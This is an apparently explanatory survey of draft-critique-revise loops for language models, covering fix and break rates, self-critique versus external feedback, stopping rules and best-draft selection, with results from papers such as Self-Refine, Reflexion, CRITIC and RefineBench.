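# Revising an AI agent's output under critique and selecting the best revision

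## What a revise-and-select loop is, and what could make it work

A revise-and-select loop is a way to get better work from an AI system without retraining it. The system writes a draft, receives criticism and writes a new version, perhaps several times. A scoring step then picks the version that goes back to the user. Programmers run such loops on code, and researchers have tried them on mathematics, science questions, speech transcripts and image tasks.

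Suppose a developer wants a Python function that takes a list of meetings, with start and end times, and returns the stretches of the day when a person is busy. Meetings that overlap or run back to back should be merged into one stretch. The developer supplies ten tests. The first draft goes through the list and joins each meeting to the previous one if the two overlap. It passes eight tests and fails the two in which the meetings are listed out of order. The failure report serves as the critique. It shows that for meetings at 13–15, 9–11 and 10–12, the function should return 9–12 and 13–15 but doesn't. The second draft sorts the meetings by start time first and passes all ten tests. In the next round, a model generates a critique of the code, which is that a meeting ending at 10 does not really overlap one starting at 10. The third draft therefore keeps such meetings separate and fails the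 back-to-back test. The three drafts have scores of 8, 10 and 9, so the loop returns the second.

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to continue the text it is given, one short piece at a time. An agent is a language model inside software that carries out the model's requests, such as running tests, and returns the results to it. At each step the model gives every possible next piece a probability, and the software draws one at random. This is called sampling, and it is why one request can lead to different drafts. Liang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models*, show GPT-4o giving different answers to the same question. The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once. An old draft or critique can influence a revision only if it is in that window, and often it is not. Wang-Lin,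 Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, studied a bug-fixing loop in which the model saw the current code but none of its history, as happens when past versions do not fit in the window.

### Four roles

The author writes the first draft. The critic, which may be a model, a tool, a test suite or a person, gives feedback on a draft. The reviser sees an earlier draft, and usually the critique, and writes a new one. The scorer gives each draft the number or verdict used to compare it with the others.

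Pan, Saxon and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, compare the author, critic and reviser to a patient, a doctor and a treatment. They also point out a trade-off in the critic's feedback. A single number makes outputs easy to rank but gives the reviser little information about what to change, while written comments can identify the fault.

The same model can draft, critique and revise, a practice called self-refinement that a 2023 method, Self-Refine, made popular. *SCREWS* (Shridhar, Jhamtani and colleagues, 2023) avoids the word "refinement" because it implies that the new version is better, when sometimes it is worse. A tool can also fill more than one role. In the meetings example, the test suite was first the critic and then the scorer, so the reviser was working towards the same tests that would grade it.

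### Where a gain can come from

The second draft may have been better than the first because the critique contained new information. The failing test was external feedback because it gave the reviser an input and an expected output that the model had not produced itself. A self-critique brings in no outside facts, so anything it adds has to come from the model noticing, on a second reading, something it missed while writing.

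But the second draft was also a second attempt, and a fresh draft written without the critique might have sorted the meetings too. More attempts raise coverage, the chance that at least one draft is right, as long as the drafts don't all go wrong in the same way. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* that additional sampling can reduce random variation but leave a shared systematic error untouched. For example, if the model always takes "busy" to exclude back-to-back meetings, every draft will contain that misreading, even if it writes twenty.

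A correct draft among three helps the developer only if the selection step picks it. Selection doesn't require critique or revision. For example, best-of-n generates n independent drafts and returns the one the scorer rates highest.

The usual way to evaluate a loop is to compare the accuracy of first drafts with the accuracy of what the loop returns. That comparison combines the effects of new information, extra attempts and selection in one number. Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, show how misleading this can be. They gave GPT-4 a hundred small graph-colouring puzzles, in which no two linked points may share a colour. It solved 16% on the first try, and nearly 40% when an exact checker rejected wrong answers and allowed up to fifteen further rounds. In this experiment, the gain came from repeated attempts and a checker that identified correct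 answers, while the content of the critique contributed almost nothing. Telling the model only that its answer was wrong worked about as well as listing all the errors. When the model gave fifteen separate answers with no feedback, and the checker picked out any correct one, the result was again 40%.

GPT-4 is an old model and graph colouring is a narrow task, so this result does not settle how much critique helps in general. In *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), by contrast, an explicit critique stage improved revision in most settings. For example, a small mathematics model's score rose from 65.0% to 67.5% on one set of competition problems.

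A gain that appears to come from revision may likewise come from selection. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a model wrote reward functions, the rules that score a game-playing program as it learns. On one task, the program averaged 58.3% with a single unrevised function and 97.6% after iterative refinement. Picking the best of three independent functions, with the same amount of training, gave 92.3%, and ten runs were too few to distinguish this result from the one for refinement.

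Before-and-after scores also reflect factors unrelated to the loop's design. For example, the reviser may be a stronger model than the drafter. In *Revision or Re-Solving?* (Ning, Li and Yu, 2026), GPT-4o-mini drafted answers to graduate-level science questions and Gemini Flash reviewed them. Accuracy rose from 33.3% to 87.4%, but Gemini Flash scored 89.9% on the same questions without seeing a draft, so the gain came from changing models. On programming problems, the wording of the request also affected accuracy. Asking the second model to review a stub with no solution in it raised accuracy by 25.9 points in one pair of models and 42.9 in another, compared with asking it to write a program.

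Revision can raise a score without improving the reasoning. If the grading software cannot read the first answer, a revision can raise the score just by fixing the format. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) separates these format effects from changes in content. Switching between two sets of prompts turned an apparent loss from revising into an apparent gain, while the part due to content stayed small and barely changed.

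So a loop has to beat something better than its own first draft. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) found that researchers often left sufficiently strong alternatives out of their comparisons. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) separates the question of whether self-criticism helps from whether it helps more than using the same number of tokens for extra samples. A user with a fixed budget needs the answer to the second question to decide what to do.

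### What one round does to accuracy

Revision can also spoil good work, as it did in the third draft of the meetings function. The fix rate f is the share of wrong drafts that a revision corrects, and the break rate b is the share of correct drafts that it makes wrong.

Let p be the share of drafts that are right before the round. Revision keeps a share 1 − b of those and adds a share f of the wrong ones, so accuracy afterwards is

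p′ = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)f

and the change is

p′ − p = f(1 − p) − bp.

One round therefore raises average accuracy only if f(1 − p) exceeds bp. With f = 40% and b = 10%, if 75 of 100 drafts start out right, a round fixes 10 and breaks 7.5 on average, a small gain. If 90 start out right, it fixes 4 and breaks 9. The same critic and reviser do harm in the second case because a better author leaves fewer wrong drafts to fix and more right ones that revision can break.

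Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, stresses that this is simple arithmetic and assumes no model of how revision works. It holds exactly for any set of tasks on which one fixed rule marks each draft right or wrong before and after revision. That rule can be matching a known answer, passing tests or meeting a stated constraint. Reitich calculates that, to break even, the fix rate must be 3 times the break rate when 75% of drafts start right, and 19 times when 95% do. At 95%, no fix rate can make up for a break rate above about 5%.

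Break rates above that level are fairly common. Reitich found that when Llama 3.2 revised 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests, 28 (7.8%) stopped passing. In *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026), a model correcting speech transcripts without access to the audio altered between 12.8% and 31.9% of the error-free transcripts, depending on the collection, though some of these figures are based on few transcripts and include mere spelling changes.

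Total scores don't show all this. Reitich went back to a published result in which GPT-4's score on 200 school arithmetic problems fell from 191 to 183 after it reviewed its own answers. Nine answers were wrong at the start. The revision may have fixed none and broken eight, or fixed all nine and broken seventeen, and either would produce the same two scores. Each case would need a different repair, because the reviser can't fix anything in the first, while in the second it fixes every wrong answer but has to learn to leave good ones alone.

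When a loop rewrites only the drafts its critic objects to, the fix rate and the break rate are each a product of two probabilities. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) writes the fix rate as the chance of detecting an error times the chance of repairing it once detected. The break rate is the chance of a false alarm times the chance that the rewrite then does damage. The back-to-back objection was a false alarm, but a reviser less inclined to accept objections could still have left the function correct.

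*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that if f and b stay the same from round to round, accuracy moves towards f/(f + b), wherever it started. This level is also the break-even point, so another round helps only when accuracy is below it and hurts when accuracy is above it. With f = 40% and b = 10%, break-even is 80%. Wang-Lin and colleagues measured f = 6.2% and b = 29.3% in one of their loops, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made one edit at a time to programs that were correct at the outset. Those rates put break-even at about 17%, so the loop could improve a set of programs only if fewer than about 17% of them were correct.

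Yang and colleagues found that their curve closely fitted five rounds of self-correction across a range of models and tasks. But the curve's constant rates are averages over cases that differ. In *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, which covers code repair with GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a failing draft was 36 times more likely to recover if another first draft for the same task had already passed. Some wrong drafts are therefore easier to fix than others, and one would expect the loop to fix the easy ones early and the fix rate among the rest to drop.

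### The score and the work

The second draft of the meetings function scored ten out of ten. Suppose it sorts the developer's own list instead of a copy, and another part of the program relies on the original order. The tests check only what the function returns, so the fault doesn't affect the score. True quality is how well a draft does the task, and it can be estimated only by a measure that wasn't used in the loop, such as tests the reviser never saw or the developer running the code for a week. Reitich makes the same distinction for models that act as judges. A judge's approval shows only that the judge accepted the answer, so counting approvals doesn't measure how many answers are correct.

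Shridhar and colleagues observe that many early methods returned the last draft. Doing so assumes that revision never makes a draft worse. Returning the highest-scoring draft lets the loop go back to an earlier version, but it relies on the scorer being accurate.

In *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding*, Tripathy and Krishnan (2026) trained a model to draw a box around an object in a picture, then look at the box and redraw it twice. The first box was right 79.6% of the time and the last 64.0%. At least one of the three was right 82.0% of the time. This last figure is coverage, and the loop could reach it only with a scorer that picked a correct box whenever there was one. Their evaluation used the answer key to do this. An earlier version of the paper reported coverage as the method's accuracy. The model's confidence in its boxes correlated only weakly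 with correctness (about 0.22), and using it to decide when to stop did worse than keeping the first box.

Anyone who sets up such a loop has to choose a critic and decide what the reviser sees and when to stop. They also have to ask whether the critic has information the author lacks, whether keeping old drafts in view helps or gets in the way, how much choosing among the drafts adds, and whether the money would be better spent on fresh drafts than on further revisions. Finally, they need a way to tell if the work has stopped getting better while the score keeps rising.

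## Running the loop: draft, critique, revise, stop

The simplest loop needs one language model and three prompts. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) describes this loop, and later designs still build on it. The drafting prompt contains the task, and the model writes an answer. The critique prompt contains the task and the answer, and the model points out what is wrong. The revision prompt adds the critique, and the model uses it to try to improve the answer. Each prompt also includes a few examples of its step, and the model needs no extra training.

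Let x be the task, M the model, yₜ the draft after t revisions and cₜ the critique of that draft. Then

y₀ = M(drafting prompt, x)

cₜ = M(critique prompt, x, yₜ)

yₜ₊₁ = M(revision prompt, x, y₀, c₀, …, yₜ, cₜ).

The critic receives only the current draft. The reviser receives every earlier draft and critique so that it can avoid repeating mistakes, although including old drafts can also do harm. The loop checks after each critique whether to stop. It ends if the critique signals that the draft needs no more work, such as with a set phrase or a high enough score, or after four rounds. It then normally returns the last draft.

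### Two rounds on one sentence

One Self-Refine task is to write a sensible sentence that uses every word on a list. Madaan and colleagues put the following example in the revision prompt to show the model a few rounds of revision. The words are animal, catch, horse, lasso and ride.

| Draft | Missing words, according to the critique | Does it make sense, according to the critique? |
|---|---|---|
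| "The horse catches the lasso and rides on it." | animal | No, because a horse can't catch a lasso and ride on it |
| "The cowboy catches a horse with a lasso and rides on it." | animal | Yes |
| "The cowboy catches the horse with a lasso and rides it." | none | Yes |

The first revision adds a cowboy, and the sentence now makes sense. The second critique correctly lists "animal" as missing, but the second revision only changes "a horse" to "the horse" and drops "on". The next critique wrongly lists nothing as missing, and the loop stops. All three drafts use four of the five words. Since this was a demonstration, it was also teaching the model to approve an incomplete sentence. A few lines of code that check for each word would have caught the omission and kept the loop running.

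### What Self-Refine gained

Madaan and colleagues tried the loop on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, all now old models. With GPT-4, the score for writing sentences from a word list rose from 15 to 45, and the share of programs the model sped up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%. Its accuracy on school mathematics rose from 92.9% to 93.1%.

The largest gains were on tasks where a judge chose between two outputs. For conversational replies, GPT-4 scored 25.4% before refinement and 74.6% after. These scores are the shares of votes that the first and refined replies received when a model compared them, so they don't mean that the share of good replies tripled. When people judged 100 pairs and could call a tie, they still clearly preferred the refined reply, which won 54 comparisons, lost 16 and tied 30. In a separate test, people also preferred refined outputs to four independent ChatGPT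 drafts.

Math scores improved so little because the critic rarely flagged errors. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. When the researchers used the answer key to send only wrong answers for revision, GPT-3.5's score rose from 64.1% to 68.9%, whereas the ordinary loop had left it unchanged. Even with the errors identified, the loop fixed only about 13% of the wrong answers.

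The scores by round, averaged over the three models, were as follows.

| Task | First draft | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-list sentences | 29.0 | 40.3 | 46.7 | 49.7 |
| Speeding up code | 22.0 | 27.0 | 27.9 | 28.8 |
| Reversing a review's sentiment | 33.9 | 34.9 | 36.1 | 36.8 |

On word lists, each round added about half as much improvement as the one before. Most of the improvement in code came in the first round, while sentiment improved slowly throughout. Word lists suit this kind of loop well because a first draft usually leaves out several of the 20 to 30 words, and each omission has an obvious fix.

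### Tools, memory and written principles

In Self-Refine, the critique relies only on the model's own reading of the draft. In each turn of the loop in *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023), the model writes a program, the software executes it, and the model explains in plain language what the code does. The explanation and the results of the run serve as the critique.

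In one of their examples, the question is which customers have both an "On Road" order and a "Shipped" order. The first query returns customers with an order of either kind, and the model's explanation of the query makes the mismatch with the question visible. The second query searches for a single order that is both "On Road" and "Shipped". No order can be both, so the database returns an empty table. The third query correctly finds the customers with each kind of order and keeps the names that appear on both lists.

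Running the code made a large difference. On translating programs from C++ to Python, the full method raised GPT-4 from 77.3% to 90.4%, but without running the tests the best result was 78.4%. Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, rose from 80.4% to 92.5% with the full method and to at most 83.9% without running the tests. Chen and colleagues used the same tests to guide the revisions and grade the results, so some of this gain could have come from fitting the tests. But on a set of Python problems they showed the model one test and held back two for grading, and GPT-4 still improved from 72.8% to 80.6%.

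*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to other tools. Its loop checks factual answers with a search engine, mathematical programs with a Python interpreter, and offensive text with an automatic toxicity scorer. On three sets of factual questions, ChatGPT's answers gained 7.7 points on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. When the model had to write its own evidence instead of searching, the gain was 2.3 points.

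The toxicity result is harder to interpret because the same tool provided the critiques, the stopping signal and the final measurements. By its measure, the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 19.2% to 4.0%. This shows that the loop could improve the tool's scores, but it is weaker evidence that a human reader would find the text less offensive.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) changed the loop so that the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong after a failed attempt. The next attempt starts with the most recent reflections, usually one to three, in the model's context. In a text-based household game, for example, an agent has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It takes the mug, walks to another desk and tries to use a lamp that isn't there. In its reflection, it plans to go to the first desk and find the lamp before looking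 for the mug, and the second attempt succeeds.

With reflections, the agent completed 130 of 134 household tasks within twelve trials. An agent that retried without reflections stopped improving after about six trials and finished about 22 percentage points lower. Both agents could retry, so this comparison isolates a benefit from the reflections. The design is still in use. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes a version that keeps only the last three reflections.

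In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used critique and revision to produce training data. They wrote 16 principles about avoiding harm. A model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, then criticised and revised each answer four times, each time using a principle drawn at random. The researchers then trained a model on the revisions.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates methods that change the model itself from methods that change the prompts, memory and tools around it. Constitutional AI changes the model and Reflexion changes the memory. Self-Refine changes neither and improves only the current answer, so nothing carries over to the next task.

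### What the critique should contain

Madaan and colleagues ask for critiques that are specific and actionable. For example, if a program adds the numbers from 1 to n in a loop, identifying the loop as the slow part makes a critique specific, and proposing the formula n(n + 1)/2 makes it actionable. A critique that contains only a request for faster code is generic.

Specific critiques helped most with reversing the sentiment of reviews, where ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific critiques, 31.2 with generic ones and zero with none. On speeding up code, the corresponding scores were 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8. ChatGPT's first drafts scored 23.9 on that task, so revising without a critique added 0.9 points, and a specific critique added another 2.7.

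They also read 35 successful and 35 failed cases in code and mathematics. In 33% of the failures the critique put the error in the wrong place, and in 61% it proposed the wrong fix. Only 6%, or two cases, came from a faulty revision after a good critique. On those tasks, a better critic would have helped far more than a better reviser. A weak model can fail at both critiquing and revising. Vicuna-13B, a smaller model, often repeated its answer or drifted into an invented conversation even when it received a correct critique.

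Critiques helped less in Constitutional AI. Bai and colleagues report that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. Large models did about as well when they skipped the critique and revised directly, probably because the revision request already told them to remove harmful, unethical or illegal content. A critique adds more when the request doesn't say what to change.

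Test results may need interpretation before a reviser can use them. Shinn and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 50 hard Rust programming problems. It solved 60% at the first attempt and still 60% when it revised from test results alone. It solved 68% when it also wrote a reflection on the failures, a gain of only four problems. Chen and colleagues made a similar comparison on larger sets, and adding an explanation to the test results changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +2.0 points for Codex, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A written diagnosis takes little enough compute to include, but the larger comparison suggests the benefit is small when the test output is already clear.

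### Rewriting the whole draft or editing part of it

Self-Refine and Reflexion both produce a complete new version. The alternative is to change only the criticized part. Such an edit is easy to inspect and undo, but it can still damage the draft, as it did in the one-edit-at-a-time loop that Wang-Lin and colleagues studied.

Editing a draft makes sense when it is nearly right, as failed programs often are. Chen and colleagues found that in the two Self-Debug tasks with tests, 60–70% of successful repairs fixed wrong output from code that was already close to a working version. Typical errors in database queries were a missing condition or a wrong column.

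Small changes won't fix a draft when the whole approach is wrong. Shinn and colleagues tested Reflexion on a simulated shopping site, where the agent had to find products that matched a customer's request. They stopped after four trials because the agent showed no sign of improving. It needed to try quite different searches, but its reflections didn't lead to any.

*Confidence-Guided Self-Refinement* (Jin, Tanno and colleagues, 2026) describes CoRefine, which makes this choice separately in each round. CoRefine adds a small neural network, the controller, to a language model that solves mathematics problems. After each attempt, the controller chooses whether to stop, re-examine the solution or try another approach. If it chooses to re-examine, the model receives the last part of its earlier reasoning and a request to look for errors. If it chooses another approach, the model receives an instruction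 to use a completely different method.

In a version that explores several solutions in parallel, the controller requested a new approach in 34.6% of its decisions and a re-examination in 20.1%, and stopped in the rest. These shares don't prove that starting again was the better choice, because many of the wrong solutions in the training data had no follow-up attempt. The researchers labelled those solutions using rules of thumb about which response would have worked.

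### When to stop

The easiest stopping rule is a fixed number of rounds, and two or three are usually enough. Gou and colleagues found that two or three corrections gave most of the benefit across their tasks. Chen and colleagues allowed ten turns, but most successful repairs finished within three. Further rounds can improve one quality while worsening another. In Constitutional AI, the first revision removed most of the harmful content, but over four revisions the harmlessness scores kept rising while the helpfulness scores fell.

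A loop with a fixed number of rounds keeps revising drafts that are already right. This can lower accuracy, as Shinn and colleagues found when they removed the tests from Reflexion on the 50 Rust problems. The agent could no longer tell when a program was correct, so it went through every round, and accuracy fell from 60% to 52%. That is again a difference of only four problems, but it is consistent with the break rates in other loops.

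An accurate stop signal avoids some of this damage. On factual questions and mathematical programs, CRITIC stops when the answer stays the same for two corrections in a row. It stops rewriting offensive text when the toxicity score drops below 10%. However, an unchanged answer can still be wrong, since a model that misreads "busy" in the meetings task could write the same wrong function every time.

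Tests give a better signal, but their quality matters. In Reflexion, the model writes its own tests for programming tasks and stops when the program passes them. On HumanEval, a set of Python problems, only 1.4% of the programs that passed were wrong, and accuracy rose from 80.1% to 91.0%. On MBPP, another set, 16.3% of the passing programs were wrong, and accuracy fell from 80.1% to 77.1%. Shinn and colleagues attribute the difference to these false passes, which end the loop while the program still has a fault. For factual questions, they decided when to retry by using the answer key, which a real user would not have.

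CoRefine's controller learns when to stop from the language model's confidence, which is high when the model's probabilities are concentrated on a few possible next pieces of text and low when they are spread over many. The controller receives a summary of confidence across the whole solution, divided into 16 stretches. The whole pattern matters because early confidence is misleading. Jin and colleagues found that wrong solutions began with slightly higher confidence than right ones but ended with lower confidence. This may explain why the controller was useful, while the single confidence figure in Tripathy and Krishnan's image task was not.

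The loop could run for 20 rounds but averaged about 2.7. With an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, accuracy rose from 58.0% for a single attempt to 81.3% on a set of problems from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, and from 80.0% to 86.7% on another competition. On 94 of 120 problems in the parallel version, most of the controller's decisions were to stop, and the answer was right on 87 of those 94 (92.6%). The stop signal was weakest on the Harvard-MIT problems, which were the hardest. There, the answer was right on 16 of the 20 problems where most decisions were to stop.

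The stopping results also call for caution because they seem to include some of the training problems. Jin and colleagues trained the controllers on 30% of the problems from these same competitions and set the rest aside for evaluation, but the stopping results cover 30 problems per competition, which is the full set for the two American Invitational Mathematics Examinations in the study. A controller might do less well on a new kind of task, and a developer would need solved examples from that task to find out.

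Agents that work in many steps can apply a stop rule to each one. Zhang, Chen and Feng (2026), in *Behavioral Controllability of Agentic Models for Information Extraction*, built an agent that reads research papers and lists the datasets they mention. It scores each step's result and retries only if the score is below a threshold, it can identify a problem, and it has retries left. Adding model-written reflections changed the agent's behaviour a good deal but improved its output only modestly. The study ran each setup once, on at most 50 papers and without a complete answer key, so it is better evidence of how people now build such agents than of how much reflection helps.

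### Replacing a draft only if the score rises

Stopping at the right time is less important if the loop can return to an earlier draft. Under an accept-only-if-better rule, the loop keeps the best-scoring draft so far and replaces it only when a revision scores higher. In the meetings example, where the drafts scored 8, 10 and 9, the rule would reject the third draft and start the next revision from the second. Letting the loop run and picking the highest score at the end also returns the best-scoring draft it produced, but it lets later revisions build on a lower-scoring one.

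The rule changes the arithmetic of a round. Suppose the scorer accepts a share a of the revisions that fix a wrong draft and a share e of those that break a right one. The change in accuracy becomes

af(1 − p) − ebp.

In the earlier case that started with 90 of 100 drafts right, unrestricted revision fixed 4 and broke 9. If the scorer accepts 90% of the fixes and 20% of the breaks, the round fixes 3.6 and breaks 1.8, so accuracy rises instead of falling with the same critic and reviser. With tests that never accept a broken draft, e is zero and accuracy can't fall.

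Self-Refine chooses which draft to return by score on two tasks. For acronyms, the critic scores each draft on qualities such as pronunciation and relevance, and the loop returns the draft with the highest total. In an example from Madaan and colleagues, four successive drafts scored 11, 17, 12 and 17 out of 25, so returning the latest draft after three rounds would have returned the one that scored 12. For conversational replies, the loop also picks the highest score but leaves the first draft out of the comparison, so it can't return the original when every revision is worse. Being able to do that is one of the main reasons to return the best draft instead of the last.

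Accepting a revision only if it scores higher works only when the scores are reliable. One example in the acronym prompt revises CSCE to CSCLE, and the total rises from 20 to 23. The only score that changes is the one for being well known, which rises from 2 out of 5 to 5, even though the comments describe both acronyms as not well known. The whole improvement is a scoring error, and the rule would have accepted the revision because of it.

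A strict rule can also block progress when a worse draft would lead to a better one. In the database example, the second query returned nothing, so a scorer that counted correct names could have ranked it below the first. But the empty table exposed the contradiction and led to the right query. A loop can reject such a draft and still keep the test result for the next revision, much as Reflexion keeps the lesson from a failed attempt.

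## Choosing the critic: self-critique or outside information

If the loop has no scorer and each revision replaces the previous draft, whether the work improves depends only on the critic and the reviser. Several papers from 2023 reported that one model could fill both roles and raise its own accuracy on reasoning tasks. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) attributed much of that improvement to the use of the answer key.

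The experiment used three sets of questions. GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems, CommonSenseQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, and HotpotQA has questions that require combining several facts, which the models had to recall from memory. A model answered, reviewed its answer and used the review to answer again, for up to two rounds. In one version, software checked each answer against the key and sent only the wrong ones back to the model. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer.

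| Model and questions | First answer (% right) | Revised, key decides when to stop | Revised twice, no key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, arithmetic | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, combined facts | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, arithmetic | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, combined facts | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

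When the answer key decided which answers to revise, the models revised only wrong ones, so the break rate was zero. Multiple choice also helped the models, because each rejection ruled out an option. The common-sense questions have five options, so blind guessing among the remaining ones would fix half the wrong answers in two tries. Guessing alone would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to about 88%, close to the 89.7% it reached.

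Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 kept its arithmetic answer about three times in four, and when it changed one, it was more likely to spoil a right answer than to fix a wrong one. The accuracy of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, fell from 62.0% to 36.5%. Huang and colleagues tried three wordings of the review request with GPT-4 Turbo, and none improved on its first answers. The GPT-4 samples were small (its arithmetic score fell by 13 questions out of 200), but accuracy fell in almost every test.

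The earlier gains in reasoning depended on the answer key in the same way, both in Reflexion's retries of factual questions and in RCI, another critique-and-revise method from 2023.

Self-Refine's gain on writing sentences from a word list came from its feedback prompt, which described the task more fully than its drafting prompt did. With the original prompts, Huang and colleagues found that refinement raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When they put the full instructions in the drafting prompt, first drafts scored 81.8, and the same refinement loop lowered the score to 75.1.

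### Finding an error and fixing it

Huang and colleagues blamed the losses on models' inability to judge their own reasoning. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues tested this by separating finding errors from correcting them. They had PaLM 2, a Google model, solve five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically or tracking objects as people swap them, in written steps. For four of the puzzles, human annotators marked the first wrong step, such as one that drops the word "hypochlorite" from the list being sorted. The annotators agreed almost perfectly. GPT-4, the best of five models, correctly located the mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 52.9% of the solutions.

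To test whether PaLM 2 could fix its errors, the researchers told it which step was wrong. It rewrote that step until it produced something different, then continued from there. This fixed between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the puzzle, while restarting from a random step fixed between 5% and 22%. Knowing the location clearly helped, but "can correct them" in the title overstates the result, because most wrong answers stayed wrong.

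Even when the model was given the exact location of a mistake, revision made some right answers wrong, because a solution can contain a faulty step and still reach the right answer. On the swapped-objects puzzle, revision fixed 43.9% of wrong answers and broke 6.7% of right ones. Tyen and colleagues calculate that those rates would raise accuracy from 50% to 68.6%, but lower it from 99% to 92.8%. The break rates are rough because each type of puzzle had only 45 solutions with right answers, except one that had 88.

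They also estimated how accurate a critic has to be. On most of the puzzles, the fix rate exceeded the break rate once the critic located about 60–70% of mistakes correctly. For each of the five puzzles, they trained a small model to find mistakes in the other four, then tested it on the one left out. This model found mistakes more accurately than a prompted PaLM 2 on four of the five puzzles, but its accuracy was still between 6% and 38%.

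### RefineBench: the same models with and without guidance

By 2025 many models could reason at length before answering and often checked their own work as they did so, so the 2023 findings might have been out of date. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including mathematics, essays from Korean universities and law questions from the California bar exam. GPT-4.1 grades each answer against a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions written for that problem, and the answer passes only if it satisfies every item. Experts reviewed 854 of the items and judged 96.1% of them appropriate.

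Each model wrote a first draft and could revise it up to four times. In self-refinement, the model received only a request to improve its answer or stop. In guided refinement, it also received the checklist items that its last draft had failed.

| Model | First draft (% passing) | Turn 5, unaided | Turn 5, guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
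| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| GPT-4o | 8.3 | 6.9 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 91.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |

Without guidance, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 2.6 points, the most of any model. With guidance, Claude Opus 4.1 reached 81.7% after one revision. Most models working without guidance stopped revising at around the third or fourth turn, although most of their answers still failed.

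The guidance behind the guided scores lists the checklist items an answer failed to meet, and GPT-4.1 then grades the revised answer on those same items. Models also wrote most of the checklists from reference answers, so an unmet item can contain part of the solution. Claude Opus 4.1's score of 98.4% therefore shows that it can carry out specific instructions, but not how it would respond to comments from a colleague who hasn't seen the checklist. The answers weren't tested separately for improvements the checklist doesn't cover.

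In another test, two models were given the whole checklist without being told which items they had failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro then reached 75.8%, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 48.2% instead of 4.6%. Much of what the models had lacked was the grader's criteria, which they didn't have when they wrote their first drafts. A user who can write such a list should put it in the drafting prompt, as Huang and colleagues did for the word lists, and see how much revision is still needed. When Lee and colleagues supplied only half the items, models fixed those and made little progress on the others.

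### People and models revising the same answers

Perhaps neither people nor models can improve an answer just by looking at it again. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* by giving both the same two-pass task. Each participant first answered a question, then saw it again with an earlier answer and its explanation, and could keep or change that answer. The earlier answer was sometimes their own and sometimes someone else's, and they received no other information.

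People improved on all three tasks. When they guessed the star rating of a film review, their average squared error fell by 17.8%. Their accuracy at matching a mathematical answer to the reasoning behind it rose from 83.0% to 88.0%, and their accuracy on questions about the order of events rose from 38.2% to 40.0%. All five models got worse at the film ratings, where their errors grew by 5.1% to 29.2%, and their accuracy on the other two tasks hardly changed.

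People had more room to improve on the ratings, though, since even their revised guesses were less accurate than the first guesses of four of the five models. The prompt also presented the earlier answer as another annotator's and asked the model to agree or disagree, which encourages changes. With a more neutral prompt, the models made far fewer revisions, and their accuracy still fell, but by less.

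Tao and colleagues also compared revising with answering again, over ten runs. On the math task, four models did about equally well either way, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly worse when revising. On the event-ordering task, revising raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 53.0% to 54.8%, a statistically significant gain, although the paper's text reports no such gain for any model. In an appendix that repeats the math task with newer models, GPT-5-mini went from 96.8% to 96.4%, which is within the variation between runs, and GPT-5.2 went from 84.2% to 83.1%.

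In a further experiment, the models were told only whether their earlier answer was right. Each question had four options, so a random guess among the other three would fix a third of the wrong answers. DeepSeek-R1 fixed 41.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.2%, GPT-4o matched chance, and the other two fixed about 17%. All five kept at least 97% of their right answers. So the right-or-wrong signal helped the weaker models mostly by keeping them from changing right answers.

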